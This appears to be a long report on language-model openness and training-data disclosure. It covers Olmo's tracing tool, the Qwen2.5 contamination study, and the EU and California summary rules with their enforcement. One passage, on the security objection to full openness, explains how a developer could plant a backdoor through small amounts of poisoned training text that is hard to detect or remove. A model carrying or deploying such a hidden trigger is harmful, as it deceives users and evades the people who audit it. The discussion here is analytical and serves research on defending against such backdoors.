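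Reading all the data for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 builds an index in advance. Suppose the entire training data were the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". The index lists the text from each word onwards, in alphabetical order:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

To trace the answer "the cat slept", the program finds where it would belong in the list, between entries 5 and 6. The entry that shares the most opening words with the answer must be next to that position, so the program compares the answer with only these two. Entry 5 shares "the cat", so that is the longest match starting at the answer's first word. The program then repeats the search from each later word in the answer. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search can rule out half of the remaining entries, so searching 4.6 trillion entries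 takes only about 42 steps.

The tool then processes the matches in five steps:

1. It keeps the longest matches and drops any that lie inside a longer one, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an average answer.
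3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the user's question and the whole answer.

The user sees the answer with the matches highlighted and can open the documents. When Olmo's output included the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words on web pages and gave the address of the source. When Olmo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, one line of its calculation was also in the post-training data.

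Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. The AIME calculation, for instance, gives the number of ways to choose four things from ten. Many problems use the same calculation, so the match does not show that Olmo was trained on this particular problem.

The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on code with renamed variables. The tool did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens. It did much worse on snippets of more than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

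Tracing can still show what a model did not copy. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to Olmo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its final decision. The decision is probably the shortest part, which would explain some of that difference, so the low overall overlap is better evidence that the model was not reciting its judgements.

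### Experiments with the data and checkpoints

Ai2 reused most of its published Olmo 3 recipe to test a new architecture, described in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced three-quarters of the model's attention layers, which compare each word to earlier ones, with layers that read the text in order and keep a compact running summary. The new model matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens.

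After the main stage of pretraining, the model scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 against 19.6). After the next stage, it led in every area of the main test suite. Merrill and colleagues also made smaller changes, such as processing twice as much text per update in the second stage, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. Both recipes are public, so readers can judge how much these changes matter. Someone comparing Llama with Qwen could not separate the effect of architecture from that of data.

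Other researchers use the checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examines how the relationship between a model's internal activity and human brain activity changes as the model learns language. The study used ten checkpoints of Olmo 2, the earliest trained on a billion tokens and the latest on about four trillion. The researchers could not have studied this change with only the final weights.

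### The dispute over Qwen2.5's mathematics scores

In 2025, several research groups found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics tests even when reinforcement learning rewarded random or wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama. Qwen may have had strong mathematical skills that almost any further training would bring out. Alternatively, its earlier training data may have included the test questions, and reinforcement learning helped it recall them.

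Outsiders could not search Qwen's training data for the questions, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs that Qwen had memorised them. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed the wording exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
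| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each question. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model, the figure fell to 2%. Mathematical ability alone cannot supply the missing words of a question, so the results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 problems.

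Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization also explained the effect of the random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. The researchers concluded that contamination was the main cause of the earlier gains.

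That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the finding that Qwen had seen the questions. Long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Random rewards might strengthen habits that help with competition problems but not with arithmetic, which would produce the same result.

An outsider could search Olmo's training data for all 500 questions and see how many were there, how often each appeared, and whether the solution was next to it. The search could miss paraphrases or translations, and it would not show how much the questions it found had raised the score. A team could measure that by training two small models, one with the questions and one without. For Qwen, researchers needed a suspicious result, a second model and newer tests to learn only part of this. They still do not know how the questions got into the data or whether Alibaba had tried to remove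 them.

### Which scientific claims each kind of model can support

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask what researchers can safely conclude from experiments on language models. They identify three problems with closed models, which they define as systems that take in text and return text by a hidden procedure.

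The *versioning problem* is that a closed model can change without its name changing. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Companies also retire old models, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5.

Basdevant and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot is more than the bare model, which creates a *credit assignment problem*. If a chatbot does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or a built-in calculator is responsible.

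The *information restriction problem* is that a model's text output alone leaves out much of what a researcher needs. Suppose a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. A model that has learned how the physical world works should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if it would choose neither word. Anyone with the weights can compare the two probabilities, but a user of a closed model can only ask it which word is more likely, and the reply may not match the model's internal probabilities.

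The researchers' conclusions depend on the purpose of the experiment.

| Purpose | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at all | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Only if researchers can overcome the versioning problem | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only if they can overcome the versioning and credit assignment problems | Sufficient |
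| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if they can overcome all three problems | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient, but may also require data or training code |

A mathematical proof produced by a closed model can be valid, because its correctness does not depend on how the model found it. Closed models are also the right choice for studying how popular products affect people. Fully open models have no separate column, but Michaelov and colleagues explain that answering questions about the influence of training data often requires the data, checkpoints or both. They name Olmo, Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM as the most open models available.

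The table rates open-weight models too favorably, as the Qwen2.5 case shows. A researcher with the weights of Qwen and Llama can reliably establish which scores higher on MATH-500, but undisclosed training data may make it wrong to conclude that Qwen is better at mathematics. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort results, but the table omits this warning for evaluations and comparisons.

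One of the researchers works at EleutherAI, which publishes Pythia, but scholars in other fields have reached similar conclusions. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise sociologists to start with small, open models, mainly because others can repeat the work. They also recommend that researchers test a model on their own task and not rely on its benchmark scores. Open models need this check too, since a fully documented model can still be bad at the task.

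### What remains undisclosed

Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 each met 17 of the 24 indicators in Islam and Zaman's audit, but not the same 17. Olmo 3 gained points for disclosing information about web crawling, the subjects its data covers and the type of hardware used. It lost points for not disclosing how much compute the final training run used, who supplied that compute, and which other models it depends on. Ai2 could presumably provide some of these missing facts in a sentence.

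Olmo and Apertus also failed the indicator for train-test overlap, as did every other release in the audit. Outsiders can measure the overlap themselves for these two, but few readers of a score table will search trillions of tokens to check it, so a published figure would still be useful. The same applies to the mix of languages, for which none of the 14 most open releases earned the point. The audit also gave none of the releases credit for outside access to their data, which seems inaccurate for datasets that anyone can download.

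Developers often train on text written by other models, and Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that those models may not be transparent themselves. In that case, publishing the text does not reveal what data the model that wrote it was trained on. Blankvoort's warning about models built on someone else's model applies to DR Tulu, a research assistant. *Project Greenhouse* does not count DR Tulu as fully open, because its developers published their own training process but started from an open-weight model with undisclosed pretraining data.

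Datasets can also change. Some of the image collections used for Apertus contain web addresses that the team used to download the pictures. A team that repeats the download in a few years will find that some pictures have changed or disappeared.

Private conversations are another difficulty. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to share anonymised chats with the Apertus researchers, according to Blick. Apertus has little of this kind of feedback compared with large companies. If the researchers train on these chats, they will have to either publish them, which could expose private details despite the anonymisation, or keep part of the training data closed.

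Even a complete record of the final training run leaves out most of the work. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploration. Like DeepSeek, Xu and colleagues disclose some of their exploration by describing failed experiments.

### The security objection to full openness

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich, one of the institutions behind Apertus, doubt that publishing everything makes a model trustworthy or secure. Much of the case for open models relies on a comparison with open source software, and they argue that the comparison fails.

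A dishonest developer could publish one dataset and train a large language model on another. A programmer can check ordinary software by building it from its source code and comparing the result with the published copy. Nobody can check a large language model this way, because current training methods give somewhat different weights each time, even with the same data and code. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway.

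The developer could also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A small amount of training text can be enough to create one, and that text is hard to find among trillions of tokens. Even if someone finds it, the developer can say that a stranger planted it on the web.

The objection also concerns attackers outside the developer, who can use published weights, data and training methods to design better attacks. Defenders can study the same material, but they have no quick and reliable way to repair a model. Light retraining often fails to remove a weakness, and full retraining is expensive.

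The paper itself contains some of the best replies. Users of a fully open model can read the code, search the data, examine the weights and repeat parts of the training. A dishonest developer has to get past all of these checks as well as the ordinary tests that a closed model must pass. Checkpoints reduce the computing needed to repeat part of the training. If a developer saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training between two consecutive ones would take about 1% of the original computing. The result would not match exactly, but a large mismatch would be suspicious. This could expose a developer who had trained on different data, but not one who had published the harmful text with the rest.

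Two methods may eventually provide better proof of how a model was trained. Researchers have used one to verify the training of models with about a billion weights, but it is not yet efficient enough for the largest models. The other runs the training inside protected hardware and lets the chip's manufacturer certify what happened. So far it has worked only for small models and fine-tuning, and users would have to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer.

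The argument about attackers applies mainly to releasing weights, which Zingg and colleagues say helps attackers most. Llama and Qwen carry the same risk because their weights are also public. Keeping the training data private would remove some of an attacker's advantage, but it would also prevent the kind of search that could have settled the dispute over Qwen2.5. That seems a bad trade for models as far behind the frontier as Olmo and Apertus, though it might be a better one for a model with dangerous abilities that no other open model has.

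The researchers do not recommend one level of openness for everyone. They suggest that a model with public weights and training methods but private data may suit some users best. They also mention the legal risk of publishing data, which was one of the Open Source Initiative's reasons for not requiring its release.

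## The EU and California rules on disclosing training data

The teams behind Olmo and Apertus chose to publish their training data, and most other developers must now by law publish at least a summary of theirs. The European Union's AI Act has required this summary for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law, AB 2013, has required a similar document since January 2026. Most leading developers have published something under these rules, but a novelist or a newspaper could seldom use it to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

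### Article 53 and open-source models

Article 53 of the AI Act, which appears in its current form on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU four main duties:

- to write technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- to tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do
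- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office

The public has a right to see only the summary. The technical documentation covers much of what outsiders would want to know about research and evaluation, but regulators must keep it confidential.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The copyright policy and the summary remain mandatory for all developers because, according to *Recital 104*, an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set".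 Llama and DeepSeek-R1 are examples of such releases.

The rules also cover models well below the frontier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a guideline threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Meta used about 380 times as many to train Llama 3.1.

### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. The form has three parts, which cover general information, data sources and data processing.

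| Subject | The developer must publish | The developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and type of data | A broad size range for each type (text, images and so on), the languages, and the latest collection date | The exact amount and the mixture of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link | The names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and of what type | Who licensed it |
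| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | The names of those not publicly known |
| Web pages it crawled itself | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names | The other domain names and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or data from its other products | How much it used |
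| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that produced it, and information about other models | The synthetic text itself |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

The size ranges are wide. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Llama 2, with two trillion tokens, and Olmo 3, with about six trillion, would fall in the same range as a model trained on two billion tokens. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used.

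These limits follow from the Act's preamble, which calls for protecting trade secrets and for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" without being "technically detailed". The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rights holders signed the agreements and already know about them. That reasoning doesn't address the needs of anyone else who wants to know whether one developer has bought exclusive access to an important archive.

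The list of domain names is the most useful item for rights holders without a contract. If a developer's crawler collected pages from 200,000 websites, the developer must name the 20,000 that supplied the most content. (Small companies need only name 5% of the domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.) A local newspaper ranked 30,000th would not be listed. It could ask the developer directly, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

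Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers did not know whether to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, or how to measure size. A single ranking by total bytes would favour video sites, because one hour of video takes up more space than many thousands of newspaper articles.

The rule also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that a developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its pages from there can name the archive and list no domains at all. A publisher could then search the archive for its own articles, but only if it knew which version the developer had used. In its April 2026 letter *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*, the trade group News Media Alliance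 complained that Common Crawl lets publishers opt out of future crawling but has not removed the material it had already collected without permission.

Blankvoort distinguishes four grades of data disclosure. The EU template requires only part of the first, a list of sources, and explicitly does not require the exact data mixture.

### Deadlines, fines and the 2026 amendment

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer must publish the summary by the day it puts a new model on the EU market. If further training makes the summary out of date, the developer must update it, normally at six-month intervals. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can no longer find some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they must state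 what is missing and why.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes changes to several of the Act's deadlines, but the deadline for the training-data summary is not among them. Article 53, which requires the summary, is unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* still gives August 2027 as the date for older models. An addition to Article 111 gives existing systems until December 2026 to mark the images, sound and text they generate, a separate requirement from disclosing training data.

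A developer that breaks the EU rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

### Five summaries at the start of 2026

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade these summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which supported the research.

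Researchers divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. Each answer earns 1 point if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and important questions carry more weight. The questions on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a grade for transparency, and those on accessibility and comprehension produce one for usefulness. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result.

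In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. In a wider search, they found four summaries from smaller developers and a file from Microsoft that resembled a summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
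| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's file lacked whole sections. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the file as its legally required summary. Phi-4 also predates August 2025, so Microsoft may not yet have had to meet the requirements.

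The middle of the ranking is less certain than the top and bottom. According to the paper, each overall score is the average of the section scores. But averaging the published section scores gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which would reverse their order. Apertus still comes first and Phi-4 last.

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so a developer with little to report can score very well. Bria, for example, says that it trained only on licensed data. The template requires almost no information about such data, so Bria scored 100% on most sections.

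In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still not published summaries of their training data, seven months after the duty began. They argued that if small teams could manage the paperwork, rich companies could too, and suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, compares the situation to a game of chicken in which each company waited for another to publish the first full summary.

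### Summaries from the leading developers

The companies began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August 2026, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. The table gives the tracker's grades for one model from each of several large developers.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
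| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax | M3 | C+ | C |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek now have summaries too. Moonshot and Alibaba are not on any of the tracker's lists, but they may still have published summaries.

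A developer can lose points in this grading without breaking the law, because the researchers count the template's optional fields as mandatory. Some omissions, however, concern mandatory items. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires the list. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version. Mistral did not identify its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. Google covered whole families of models with a single document.

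The researchers also object to noncommittal wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content. A reader cannot tell from this whether Microsoft filtered the data for that model.

Even a well-graded summary gives only moderate detail. Domyn's *Summary of training data* (2026), which received a B+ for both qualities, describes part of its data as "56 languages extracted from FineWeb2-HQ and HPLT, with tiered weighting". A researcher can look up the two datasets, but not the weight Domyn gave each language.

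The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one. They include several versions of IBM's Granite and two of Writer's Palmyra models, although IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also on the list, so its users have the weights and an unusually careful safety study but no summary of the data. The list is preliminary. Palmyra X5, for instance, came out in the first half of 2025, so Writer may have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

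When the Commission published the template, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly not done this. Both have published summaries for intermediate versions such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though the lab found none for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

In late August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent AI companies its first formal requests for information under the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of them had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the same number for all the requests, including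 those about safety, so the number about summaries may be lower. The Commission did not name the companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not announced any violations.

A false summary would be harder to detect than a missing one, because only employees can compare it with the training data. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

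### California's AB 2013

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, so older models get no long grace period. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It does exempt a few kinds of system, such as those that only operate aircraft or serve national security.

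California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data, cleaned it, or used synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets contain personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent.

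California's law goes further than the EU template by requiring a statement about copyrighted material and an explanation of how the datasets serve the system's purpose. But it provides no standard form, doesn't require a list of domain names and doesn't define "high-level". It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

The resulting documents are short and general. OpenAI gives a single description for all its systems, listing public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. This is hardly more than it had already disclosed in its system cards. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the training-data documentation from Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026. The company says its datasets include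 public-domain material and "content that may be subject to intellectual property protection". That statement addresses one of California's 12 topics, but it would be true of nearly any large collection of web pages.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company makes three main arguments. The law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It destroys trade secrets, which are property, without compensation. And it is too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

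California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level information that helps people compare products, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI's published summary for Grok 4.5, which follows the more detailed EU template, supports the state's argument. xAI could answer that complying with EU rules doesn't waive its constitutional rights in the US, and that the existing summaries are vague because nobody has yet enforced a stricter reading.

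On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited their court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by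 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

If the appeal judges require California to meet the strictest First Amendment test, companies could use the ruling against many other disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* gives the state laws on AI safety reports in California, New York and Illinois as examples. A narrow ruling that the training data law is too vague, or that it takes property, would threaten those laws much less.

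### Copyright, competition and privacy

Lawsuits give developers a strong reason to disclose little about their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The claims concerned where Anthropic got its copies, which is the kind of information a full list of sources would include. Meta named Books3 as a source for Llama 1, and authors later sued over it. If a developer names no such collection, authors have to look for passages the model has memorised, and for most books only small amounts can be found this way.

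The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had read by August mentioned a data source that was the subject of a lawsuit. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary does not list the sites the company scraped.

Fear of lawsuits explains developers' silence but doesn't justify it, since the EU adopted the rule partly to help rights holders enforce their rights. Developers' one fair complaint is that, because the law on training is unsettled, a company that discloses a lawful source may still have to pay for years of litigation that a less candid rival avoids. Requiring every developer to disclose the same facts would reduce that disadvantage.

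How much disclosure would help competitors depends on the type of information. A developer may spend heavily to find the best data mixture and filters, which a rival could then copy cheaply. Neither law requires developers to disclose the exact mixture, though California requires them to explain why they cleaned their data. The names of sources are less valuable, particularly when nearly every developer uses Common Crawl. xAI argues that even a partial list could show competitors what to collect. This is most plausible for an unusual private archive, and the EU template already lets developers withhold the names of private datasets that are not publicly known.

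Privacy is a good reason not to publish a whole dataset, which may contain people's addresses or medical histories, but a poor reason to withhold a summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers need not disclose any personal information to describe their user data. Developers may also have a self-interested reason to withhold a summary, since admitting that they scraped personal data could invite complaints under data protection law. In July 2026 the EU's data protection board opened a consultation on draft guidelines for web scraping by AI developers.

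### Will Orr's objection to source lists

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) doubts that longer lists, which many critics of the summaries want, would make companies accountable. A list shows what data a dataset contains, but not why the developer included that data, what it rejected or how anyone could contest those choices. Orr argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions, which the documentation later presents as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers don't notice that the developer could have chosen differently.

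His main example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find and prioritise new pages. Research on crawlers suggests that the methods used can favour older, well-connected, English-language institutional sites. A developer could name every domain it crawled without revealing that it took a million pages from one site and ten from another.

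The original Llama supports Orr's point. Meta preferred pages like those Wikipedia cites, which probably favoured some writers and subjects over others, and a source list alone would not have revealed that preference. The Apertus team gave the sort of explanation Orr wants. It compared two ways of applying website owners' objections and explained its choice, so readers who disagree can challenge its reasoning.

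Orr's criticism applies more to some readers than to others. Someone who studies bias needs to know how the developer selected and filtered the data. A photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her website needs the list of domains, and an explanation of the company's reasoning would not help her. A developer's stated reasons are also harder to check than a list of domains. The developer could write a flattering account of its decisions afterwards, and an outsider without the data or internal records could not disprove it.

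## The leading models at the end of 2026 on all four kinds

The table below compares twelve current models from twelve developers. Four are closed and eight have weights that anyone can download. The last three columns record what each developer disclosed, so outside tests such as Gray Swan's do not count. The marks have these meanings:

- *Partial* and *none* follow the three-step scale in the first section.
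- *Not found* means that the release material examined contained nothing on the point, though another document may cover it.
- *Not checked* means that this comparison did not cover the developer's documents on the point, so the mark implies nothing about the developer.

Some cells are based on an earlier version of the model, which is named there. The letters are the AI Accountability Lab's transparency grades for the training data summaries that EU law requires.

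| Model | Weights and licence | Architecture and compute | Training data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | None | Partial (Fable 5.1 summary: C) | Partial: long system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Not checked | Partial (GPT-6 Astra summary: C+) | Partial: long system card |
| Gemini 4 | Closed | Not checked | Partial (Gemini 3 Pro summary: C+) | Not checked |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | Not checked | Partial (Grok 4.5 summary: C) | Not checked |
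| Muse Spark Open | Open; licence not checked | Not checked | Partial (Muse Spark summary: C) | Not checked |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open; licence not checked | Not checked | Partial: one filter described | Partial: hacking scores with and without the filter |
| GLM-5.3 | Open; licence not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Qwen 3.8 | Open by Mozilla's count; licence not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
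| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open; licence not checked | Not checked | Partial (V4 summary: D+) | Not checked |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open; permissive licence | Partial: architecture and amount of training | Partial: much of the data can be downloaded | Partial: settings and code |
| Amazon Ergo | Open; Amazon's own licence | Partial: architecture, relative compute | Not found | Partial: scores on 12 benchmarks |
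| Mistral Large 4 | Open; restrictive licence | Partial: architecture | Not found | Partial: scores with an incomplete method |

Sixteen of the 36 cells in the last three columns are unchecked, and only the rows for Claude, Nemotron, Ergo and Mistral are complete. None of the checked cells has a full mark.

### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nvidia declined to take part in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but its Nemotron model is the only one in the table known to come with a large part of its training data.

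Nvidia (2026) released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for models instead of software. The model is a "mixture of experts", with many small networks of which only a few are used for each token. Nvidia (2026) reports 550 billion weights, with 55 billion active at a time, and about 20 trillion pretraining tokens. According to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, a DeepLearning.AI article, pretraining had two phases, the first with 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia then fine-tuned the model, applied reinforcement learning in several fields, and trained it to imitate several "teacher" models.

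These figures let a reader estimate the computing power that Nvidia used. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, that gives

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a sixth of the figure Meta published for Llama 3.1. The estimate leaves out post-training and failed experiments. The same calculation is impossible for Ergo and Mistral Large 4, which have about as many active weights as Nemotron, without knowing how many tokens their developers used.

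| Part of the release | What Nvidia provides |
|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable, with commercial use allowed |
| Pretraining data | Datasets to download; share of the 20 trillion tokens not found |
| Post-training data | Practice tasks and datasets for reinforcement learning (stated for Nemotron 3 Super) |
| Training recipe | Published from start to finish (stated for Nemotron 3 Super) |
| Tests | Settings, software and a tutorial for repeating them |
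| Train-test overlap | Not found |

Two rows of this table rely on the documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the same family. In that documentation, Nvidia writes that "all datasets are disclosed" and that it has "released" the datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer can disclose a dataset just by naming it, without making it available. Without knowing what share of the 20 trillion tokens is available, a reader cannot tell whether another team could come close to Nvidia's mixture or would have to replace much of it.

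The licences for the data also vary. Nvidia publishes ClimbMix, a pretraining dataset, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A start-up therefore may not use it for a product, even though OpenMDW lets it sell products based on Nemotron's weights. Nvidia reports that NanoChat, a project for training small models cheaply, adopted ClimbMix as its default dataset, and that this cut the chip time needed to match GPT-2 by about a third compared with its previous dataset.

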